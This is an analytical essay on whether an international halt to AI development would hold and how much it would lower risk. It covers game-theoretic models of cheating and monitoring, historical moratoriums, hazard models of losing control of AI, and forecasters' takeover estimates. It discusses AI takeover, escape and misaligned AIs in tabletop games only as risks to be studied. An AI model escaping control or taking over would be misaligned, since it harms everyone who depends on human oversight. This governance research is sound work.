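Scher and colleagues designed their halt to last until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, so it is meant to end with an authorised restart. To reach that restart, each government has to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it throughout the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a model of two countries to estimate how long that preference might last.

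One country leads another in AI by six months. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly start advancing again. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

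Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and the total doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. After a year of full compliance, a secret project by the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

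The table gives the payoffs for one country, in arbitrary units.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival finds out in time. Cheating is then worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 2.5 from pausing unless *p* is at least 32%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about one in three cheats in time to deter cheating.

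How much monitoring that takes depends on the time available. If inspectors would expose a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then:

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project. Halving the window doubles the m required. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing.

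| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The value of pausing falls to 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

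The agreement lasts longer if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Pausing together is then safer, and its value rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, without cooperation having failed, because a new secret project could no longer catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice the original amount, the countries never agree.

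### What the model leaves out

These dates depend on illustrative payoffs, and the paper stresses that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Different assumptions change them a lot. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. It also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months rather than every six.

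Agreements between similar rivals are especially fragile. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries could never sustain a pause at the standard cost of monitoring. They could begin one if monitoring cost half as much. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, evenly matched states will join a mutual pause at a lower level of fear than the weaker of two unequal states will. Together, the two models suggest that close rivals may find a pause easier to agree on but harder to keep.

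In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss, as if the follower could immediately use its lead to get its way. But in the paper's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader and still loses. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing by cheating.

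Fear can also weaken the agreement, because governments that want a pause out of fear of a race may be too afraid to enforce it by threatening to race. If a race would end in catastrophe in 80% of cases, as the paper's simulation of AI development implies, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

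The model's most important assumption is that the countries keep adding chips. Fithian and Holliday's plan would stop the production of training chips, so a secret project started in the second year would have little more hardware than one started in the first. The model then implies that the time to respond would hardly shrink, unless researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same chips. The model also covers one round of decisions at a time. Countries that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more reason to keep it, but false alarms could make them abandon it sooner.

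If the model is roughly right, pauses of five years or more will be rare in worlds where computing power keeps growing and monitoring is expensive. Long pauses would happen mostly in worlds that restricted chips, found cheap ways to inspect data centres, or had governments that didn't want to cheat. Somebody who learns that AGI arrived after a fifteen-year pause can infer that her world probably had at least one of these advantages for much of that time, but not that it still had one when the pause ended.

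### Chips that a rival can destroy

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines the plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its creators call a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan aims for an authorised restart despite rapid growth in computing power. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. During the pause, AI systems as capable as top human experts work on alignment under close supervision.

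The plan has a deadline because its supporters expect a longer agreement to fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason for the deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Training is also getting cheaper, and inspectors couldn't find every project once a university's computers were enough. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the countries should get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

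Meanwhile, a growing stock of chips would make a breakdown much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies in the scenario also have to publish the new algorithms they find, and regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. The earlier example of 100 worlds assumed the same 60% risk for every breakdown, but in this scenario a late breakdown would probably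 be worse than an early one.

The scenario's solution is to let each country destroy the other's new computing power. The United States would build nearly all of its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and their chips would stop working unless China kept renewing their permission to run. China would build in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other could shut off its chips and bomb its data centres, ideally without killing anyone. A country that discovered cheating could therefore stop the race, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* it can only join.

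Forethought doubts it would work. Detecting a violation might take several days, and by then the cheating country could have finished or copied its best models to a safe place. It might also have troops ready to defend its data centres. More countries would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near the United States and the rest near China, neither power could shut down Europe's AI without the other's help.

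The greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with mutual destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and starting attacks that would destroy both countries' data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might not even improve its position. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but after mutual destruction it would have about a tenth as much, because the United States would have more old chips in storage.

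A president who had not lived through the scare that produced the deal might hesitate for a few days, and that could be too long. Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without asking a human. That would make the threat more believable, but people would give up control over an act of war to avoid losing control of AI. A government might also be tempted to destroy a rival's data centres during a quarrel over trade or Taiwan, so some pauses might break down because of the measure meant to protect them.

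Forethought leans towards restricting chips at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy those they already have. A drawback is that large models that reason in plain language may be easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that don't.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario would go further and dismantle the chip industry. Governments would destroy the factories, the most advanced machines and many existing chips, and scatter the engineers who know how to make chips. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which they could use to agree on another pause. A defender of the scenario replies that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had destroyed the rest. By 2040, a secret project might be a few years from automating AI research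 while negotiations over a joint restart dragged on. The commenter thinks spies would probably find the project first, and that its chips would wear out after about five years.

Under this proposal, a breakdown wouldn't lead straight to AGI, so more worlds might agree on a second pause or never build it. Those that did build it after a breakdown would have had years of warning.

### How earlier moratoriums ended

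History offers some real endings, though none involves AI. Five of the best-known moratoriums ended, or have so far failed to end, in different ways:

| Moratorium | Who stopped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biologists, voluntarily | Authorised restart under safety rules |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government | Authorised restart with extra review |
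| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Breakdown when the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Most countries, by treaty | Secret violation by the Soviet Union; the treaty remains in force |
| Human cloning, since the 1990s | Dozens of countries, by law | Still in force |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, scientists agreed that most of this work could go ahead with suitable containment, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976. The accidents people had feared didn't happen, and the agency later relaxed the rules. But the biologists mostly needed better laboratories and weakened bacteria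 that would die outside them, and alignment may be a harder problem than that.

Gain-of-function research can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. The US government stopped funding some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up a system to review risky proposals. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Officials can thus authorise a restart under safeguards that their successors judge inadequate, and if the technology were AGI, there might be no chance to change course.

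The pause in nuclear testing is closer to an AI pause, since it involved rival superpowers with a great deal at stake. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They never agreed on inspections, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States followed within weeks. In 1962, the year after the pause ended, countries carried out more nuclear tests than in any other year. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

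The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected a violation but had little proof until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. For many years, then, an outsider could have believed the agreement was holding. People living through an AI pause with no visible violations could make the same mistake, and they might have much less time to discover a secret AGI project.

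Human cloning is the clearest example of a ban that has held. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, although scientists have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. This ban has been easier to keep because few people want a clone and no country would become much richer or stronger by allowing cloning. A country that built AGI before its rivals might gain enormously, so the temptation to cheat on a pause would be far greater.

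Barnett divides moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lift, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and those that become lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. He expects an AI pause to last by default, because there is no known way to prove that an advanced system isn't hiding its intentions. Strict regulation might be enough to sustain a pause without a ban. American law allows new nuclear power plants, but strict regulation helped keep the country's nuclear capacity roughly flat from 1990.

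This division is useful for predicting how long a pause will last, but it has no separate category for pauses that break down. It counts nuclear testing as a lasting ban because a treaty eventually followed, even though the original moratorium had collapsed two years earlier. That gap did not prevent a treaty on weapons tests, but if an AI pause collapsed for two years before governments agreed on a permanent ban, somebody might build AGI in the meantime.

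Barnett's division also matters for the conditional risk. If a long pause usually becomes a permanent ban, most pausing worlds never build AGI. The few that do might have unusually good safety research, or their ban might have failed. So the more often bans last, the less we can infer from a typical pausing world about the ones that build AGI.

Of the five cases, two were restarts, two were breakdowns and one is a ban that has held, but we can infer very little about the odds from them. They aren't a random sample, because people remember moratoriums that ended dramatically or became models for later ones. Even in a random sample, two restarts out of five would be compatible with a true restart share anywhere from about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval).

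Both restarts came within about three years, so neither moratorium would count as a long pause. The two cases so far that have lasted more than five years are the biological weapons treaty, which a major power violated, and the bans on human cloning, which nobody has lifted. Another case suggests that governments can restart a technology safely after a long pause. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from late 1998 until May 2004, and then began approving them again.

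None of these moratoriums combined the features that would make an AI pause hard to predict. The biologists of 1974 had little money at stake, and the nuclear powers already had working weapons when they stopped testing. No one had to worry that the paused technology would become cheaper to build in secret every year and also help its developers improve it.

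## How much would the pause itself change the risk?

We need to estimate the effect of a pause itself to tell how much of the difference in risk between pausing worlds and others comes from selection. The evidence is a mathematical model with assumed inputs, plus arguments about what researchers and developers would do during a pause.

### Danger and learning

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a developer whose AI can already do all of its software engineering, up to the point where AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this climb takes 18 months. The chance per month of an irreversible loss of control at time t, if it has not happened yet, is:

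λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the best system's capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the climb to 1 at the end. Each month of running a system gives it another chance to escape, and h(F) is that danger per month. Gaining capability adds a separate danger because nobody yet knows how a new system will behave, and k(F) is that danger per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by Ḟ, the speed at which capability rises, turns it into a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both dangers.

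Adding up λ over the whole climb gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39, so halving H would lower the probability to 50%.

During a pause Ḟ is zero, so the danger from steps disappears. The existing system is still dangerous to run, but less so each month as researchers learn more. When development restarts, what they learned also makes every later system safer.

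The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. In its worked example, the risk is 75% for a full-speed climb and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan treats the second figure as the result of a 12-month pause in which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power doesn't grow. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The benefit of pausing is therefore partly an input to the model, and anyone who doubts that a year's delay could cut the risk from 75% to 40% has reason to doubt the results below.

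### Two or three years

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the same economist, applies this equation to its leader and follower. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The table compares the probability of catastrophe if the two countries race with the probability if both keep to a pause.

| | 18-month climb | 36-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
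| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The racing figure in the first column is 80% rather than 75% because the second country adds its own risk. That country also accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk that remain after a three-year pause in the slower case. If the agreement made that country do as much safety research as the leader, the remaining risk would fall to 1.5%.

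These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish the climb ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Without that assumption, a race in the faster case ends in catastrophe 99% of the time, and a two-year pause lowers this only to 79%. The pause therefore removes either nearly all of the risk or about a fifth of it, depending on whether the first country to finish ends that danger after the pause is over.

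Many people would think a starting risk of 75% is too high. In the model, a two-year pause removes about 96% of the cumulative hazard of a race, and that proportion stays the same if every danger is scaled down by the same factor. If the leader's own full-speed risk were 25%, a race would carry a risk of 28%, and a two-year pause would reduce it to about 1.4%. That is a reduction of 27 percentage points, compared with 73 when the starting risk is 75%.

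These pauses all last less than five years, the minimum for a long pause, and all begin when AI can already write its developers' code. A fourth year lowers the risk only slightly, from 2.3% to 1.5%. The model is much less informative about a ten-year pause that begins with weaker systems.

### A pause that teaches nothing

If researchers learn nothing during a pause and computing power doesn't grow, the pause can only add risk, because people spend extra months with a dangerous system.

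If computing power keeps growing, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. Gan again assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a one-year pause the developer restarts with four times as much and does research twice as fast. The developer then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, and runs each of those systems for less time.

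A 12-month pause at the start of the climb adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.20. The risk falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A later pause holds the world at a more dangerous level. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk to about 83%.

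Oddly, going faster after a pause makes people safer in the model. A given step up is equally dangerous whether developers take it in a week or a year, so going faster only reduces the time they spend with each system. Gan points out that catching up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

### Compute overhang

Critics of a pause have long worried that developers would catch up afterward, because computing power that accumulated during the pause would speed up their progress. This accumulated computing power is called a compute overhang. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years.

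Developers normally correct one system's faults before they build a slightly stronger one, and can use the older system to help check the new one. After a sudden jump in capability, they may have no time to correct faults, and the systems they trust may be too weak to understand the new one.

The assumptions in Gan's model imply a much larger overhang. After a three-year pause, the climb that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6. Extending the formula to longer pauses gives about a month after five years and about a day after ten. In the model, this faster climb lowers the risk, which is hard to believe. If doubling the speed of a step also doubled its danger, a rough calculation with the model's other numbers gives a risk of about 78% after a wasted 12-month pause at the start, compared with 70% in the original version.

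An overhang matters only if developers are free to use it. After a one-year pause, a developer could follow its original schedule by putting 12.5% of its computing power into making AI more capable, instead of the 50% it would have needed before. If it spends the year on safety research and then keeps to that schedule, the risk in Gan's single-developer model is 15%. If it goes back to putting 50% into making AI more capable, the risk is 20%. Going faster leaves less time to learn as AI becomes more capable, so the overhang reduces the benefit of a pause even where speed itself does no harm.

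Governments could also halt production of training chips, as in Fithian and Holliday's plan, so that far fewer chips would accumulate. Critics in 2023 were mostly responding to proposals that restricted software but not hardware. A cap on the chips developers use after the pause is a weaker safeguard than a limit on chip production, because nobody would enforce the cap if the pause broke down instead of ending in an authorised restart.

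### Research without new models

A more basic objection is that safety research needs new models to study. When GPT-4 was the most advanced model, critics argued that alignment researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems, and that GPT-4 behaved well enough that they had little left to learn from it. The critics saw the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of pause. Researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory, much of which the critics consider useless or misleading. On this view, plausible guesses would become orthodoxy during another pause because no experiment could refute them.

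The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can learn much more from the models of 2026, as Amodei argues, and Chen and colleagues' agents made progress without a new frontier model. Researchers before 2020 had nothing like these models, so their record is weak evidence about a pause that starts with the models we have now.

Gan tests a version of the objection in which stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn at the start of the climb is useless by the end. In this version, a 12-month pause works best if it starts in month 9, which lowers the risk from 75% to 27%. Pausing immediately lowers it to 30%. If only one of these two effects is real, waiting gains almost nothing. So an early pause can provide most of the benefit even if the critics are right about what makes research productive.

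But the comparison covers a single year, in which researchers keep learning from the same system at a constant rate. They would probably run out of useful experiments during a ten-year pause. Strict rules could make that happen sooner. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms, which is often hard to separate from work on making models behave. If officials had to approve each experiment, safety research might slow down along with everything else.

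### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also expects researchers to learn most about safety from the system capable of AGI itself. He assumes moderate progress on safety until developers have that system. A "safety windfall" follows, with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress and about another year of fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

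In many versions of his model, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then wait for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Sometimes speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because it brings the windfall sooner. A long pause on frontier development instead extends that first stage, when researchers don't yet have the real system.

Bostrom would let tests determine how long to wait. In one version, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Researchers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

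His optimum carries more risk than the lowest achievable level because he also counts the lives of people who will die while they wait. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/1,400).

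The same figures show why he favours short delays. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from launching is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. In the faster case in the table for two countries, a third year of pausing lowers the risk from 6.7% to 2.3%, so this test would justify it. A fourth year would not pass the test, because it lowers the risk only to 1.5%. A comparison of risk alone would still show a benefit from the fourth year, since fewer worlds would lose control.

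Bostrom deliberately leaves people not yet born out of this analysis, and notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be right if future generations count too. His result also depends on how fast people are dying. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without AGI.

The plan also has a practical weakness. Developers would have to race until they had the most valuable technology ever built, then stop when they had the most to lose by stopping. A world would need an agreement ready before then, and racing could make one harder to reach.

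### Less careful developers

Critics also expect a pause to shift AI development to people who take fewer precautions. Researchers who care least about safety could move to countries outside the agreement, or stay where they are and secretly train models on foreign computers. Governments that had not joined would see a chance to get ahead.

This is a strong objection to a pause in a few Western countries, the kind the critics thought most likely. A long pause would include the main AI powers, so these researchers would have fewer places to go, though they could still move to smaller countries or join hidden projects.

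*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that the harm depends on whether the careless developer catches up. If the leading country pauses alone for 12 months, works on safety and restarts just before its rival catches up, the risk falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both countries pause for a year. But if the leading country paused for longer, its rival would overtake it.

Slowing only the leading country can be worse than racing. A monthly limit on how much risk the leader may take lowers that country's own risk from 75% to 65%, but if a rival keeps racing, it raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mostly in the late stages of AI development, so the less careful country catches up when both have extremely capable systems. A badly enforced international pause could have the same effect if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones kept working.

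### Where a pause helps most

The effect of a pause therefore varies with the traits that influence whether worlds pause. *Alignment difficulty* can raise or lower the effect. A pause can remove more risk if alignment is hard because AI systems are very dangerous, but less if it is hard because people learn little from research. In the table below, Gan varies how much people learn from safety research and adjusts the other dangers so that the risk without a pause is always 75%. Each pause lasts about a year and starts at the best time for a single developer.

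| How much research teaches, compared with the main example | Risk if the freed computing power goes to safety research | Risk if all computing power serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 54% | 69% |
| Half as much | 40% | 67% |
| The same | 20% | 63% |
| One and a half times as much | 10% | 58% |

Pauses help most in worlds where AGI is dangerous but research makes steady progress. They do little where the risk is already low, since a pause can reduce a 5% risk by at most 5 percentage points.

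*Shared worry* largely determines which of the two right-hand columns applies. Developers who fear losing control are more likely to use their idle chips for safety research, while those who stopped only because they had to may instead sell more of their existing products. Even if research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the worried developers end up safer than the others do in the main example.

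*Coordination capacity* matters most for the parts of a pause that one country can't manage alone. Governments that cooperate well can require the weaker country to match the leader's safety research, limit chips or their use after a restart, and keep outsiders from catching up. However, such governments might have arranged some of these things without a pause, in which case the pause itself would reduce the risk by less.

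## What numbers have forecasters given, and what do they measure?

Some forecasters have estimated these risks directly, and their most recent estimates are much lower for futures in which the main powers slow AI down together, by more than 60 percentage points in one case. But none of the estimates below separates the effect of the delay from the effect of being in the kind of world that would agree to it. The estimates also come from a small number of people, many of whom already thought AI was very dangerous.

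In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of two forums how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The forecasting platform Metaculus put the question to its own users a month later, in Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). A narrower question on the same platform comes from will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

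Two later estimates depend on what people do about the risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares five levels of effort in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Kokotajlo discussed the risk with and without an international deal in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

| Forecast | Outcome | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 65% if AGI arrives before 2025 | 45% if it arrives after 2060 |
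| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | Existential catastrophe caused by AGI | 50% if AGI arrives before 2030 | 15% if it arrives in 2060–99 |
| will_aldred's question, October 2025 | Human extinction within five years of AGI | 2% | The same: AGI is the only condition |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | 75% with almost no effort to prevent it | 7% with strong international cooperation |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AIs turning on people (highest), total catastrophe (lowest) | "More likely than not" under current conditions | About 15% under Plan A, a US–China deal |

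The outcomes are too different for an average of these figures to be meaningful. People could permanently lose control of AGI and still be alive five years later, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, give 2% for extinction and a much higher figure for existential catastrophe.

Lifland's outcome is also broader than loss of control because he thinks humanity very likely needs powerful, aligned AI to achieve its potential. A world that kept control of its AI but never solved alignment might therefore still count as a catastrophe.

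Two panels of forecasters gave very different estimates of the risk from AI, but neither panel's question mentioned a pause. In one large tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both figures include worlds that never build AGI. A team of eleven forecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe at 38%, with individual answers from 4% to 98%.

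### Estimates by date

About 40 people answered Lifland's five questions. Their median estimates fall much faster than his own:

| AGI arrives | Lifland | Median answer | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% | 50% |
| 2025–29 | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 2030–39 | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040–59 | 50% | 46% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 34% | 15% |

The Metaculus figures are probably the community's forecast, although Metaculus labels the column "My Prediction". Lifland's post did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different systems in mind.

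Lifland estimated that about half of all futures avoid catastrophe, and he explained his answers by dividing those futures into three groups. In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out to be fairly easy. In another 20%, researchers solve it through hard technical work, with little help from governments. In the last 20%, the technical work is also hard, but governance slows AI down and gives researchers a long time with systems that are useful to study and too weak to cause a catastrophe.

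This last group is close to the worlds that interest us, but Lifland doesn't give the number needed to work out their risk. He estimates how often people slow down and succeed, but not how often they slow down and fail. Suppose that every slowed-down world that avoids catastrophe belongs to this group:

| Share of all worlds that slow down this way | Risk in those worlds | Risk in the rest |
|---|---|---|
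| 25% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

His published figures are therefore compatible with slowed-down worlds being much safer than the others, equally safe or more dangerous. He probably thought they were safer, since he lists slowing down as a way to succeed.

Lifland was also unsure whether later AGI would make this kind of success more likely. The developers leading a later race might not care about alignment, which would make coordination harder. But he expected more warning shots if AGI took longer, and guessed that the overall effect was slightly positive.

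A risk estimate that assumes AGI arrives at a given date combines all the reasons it could arrive then, as Rice's list of causes showed. One respondent, for example, expected AGI soon, but said they would have put the overall risk below 50% if they had agreed with forecasters who expected it decades later. When they imagined AGI arriving in 2042, they gave some probability to worlds where those forecasters had been right about the technology, and the rest to "weird" worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban that lasts until North Korea builds AGI.

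The respondent thought the weird worlds were more dangerous because AGI would be cheaper to build, the compute overhang would be larger, and progress would be faster once it resumed. This forecast is about a pause that breaks down, and it compares worlds with a ban to worlds where technology is slow. The respondent could therefore still believe that a world with a ban is safer than the same world would have been without one.

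The same question can also change meaning over time. In 2022, many people could imagine AGI arriving in 2065 simply because it was hard to build. Kokotajlo now expects AI to take over all AI research by about the end of 2028. Someone with his views who learned that AGI had arrived in 2065 would suspect a ban, a war or some other major interruption, so their estimate for late AGI would mostly cover such worlds. A forecaster who expects slow progress would still be thinking mainly of difficult engineering.

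### Estimates by effort

Greenblatt avoids some of this ambiguity by describing how people get time to work on safety. His five plans require less and less political will:

| Plan | Who acts | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months |
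| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Plan A is slow, controlled development of powerful AI and doesn't require a complete halt, so its risk could differ from that of a long pause. He thinks people should mostly work on Plans C and D.

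The risk falls by 68 percentage points between Plan E and Plan A, but the amount of time and the kind of world both change. To separate their effects, Greenblatt would have to estimate the risk in a world with Plan A's political will but no extra time. If he thought that risk was 60%, the time would account for 53 points of the difference and the kind of world for 15. If he thought it was 25%, because governments that cared so much would find other ways to make AI safe, the time would account for 18 points and the kind of world for 50.

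The gap between Plan A worlds and all others is probably smaller than 68 points, because many worlds that fail to cooperate internationally would still follow Plan B, C or D, which are less dangerous than Plan E.

Greenblatt had also answered Lifland's questions in 2022, giving 73% if AGI arrived before 2025 and 28% if it arrived after 2060. Ten years gained through strong cooperation thus lowered his estimate to 7%, while a delay of more than 35 years for unspecified reasons had lowered it only to 28%. His views may have changed in the three years between the estimates, and takeover is not quite the same as existential catastrophe. But the comparison suggests that his estimate depends a good deal on how people get the extra time and what they do with it.

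### Estimates for AI 2040

The AI Futures Project also calls its preferred course Plan A. In this scenario, *AI 2040*, the US and China make a deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months that year while they set up monitoring. Development pauses again, at top-expert level, from 2035 to 2040. If researchers hadn't solved alignment by 2040, the plan would let the second pause continue indefinitely.

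The scenario's authors think there is a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe in that case at about 15%, and compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve dangerous AIs they believe are safe, probably in the first years of the deal. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. His 15% therefore seems to average over cases where the deal breaks down and cases where regulators authorise a restart.

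According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario behind the 15% estimate also gives America "some extra foresight and determination" and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. A government like that might handle AGI better even without a deal. If so, part of the difference between 15% and the risk under current conditions comes from the better government rather than the deal.

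In another interview that month, Kokotajlo gave a figure of 70%, which many people took to be the chance of human extinction. Ryuta Hamamoto, a columnist for the company TIMEWELL, points out that it was the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. If this is his overall estimate, and "total catastrophe" means roughly the same thing, we can work out the risk he would give without Plan A:

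0.70 = P(Plan A) × 0.15 + P(no Plan A) × P(catastrophe | no Plan A)

If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, the risk in worlds without it is about 73%, and if it has a 20% chance, about 84%. The risk in worlds that follow Plan A would be 58 to 69 percentage points lower. But this is the total difference between the two groups, and none of these figures measures how dangerous the Plan A worlds would have been without the plan.

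Lifland also works at the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo was one of the people who answered his questions in 2022. Gan's model, which produces even larger reductions in risk, uses the project's judgments as inputs. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

### Choosing which games begin with a deal

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most games start a few months before AI can do AI research without people, and six or seven turns cover roughly a year. Players usually race, let AIs improve themselves and give them more and more control, until misaligned AIs could easily take over. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned.

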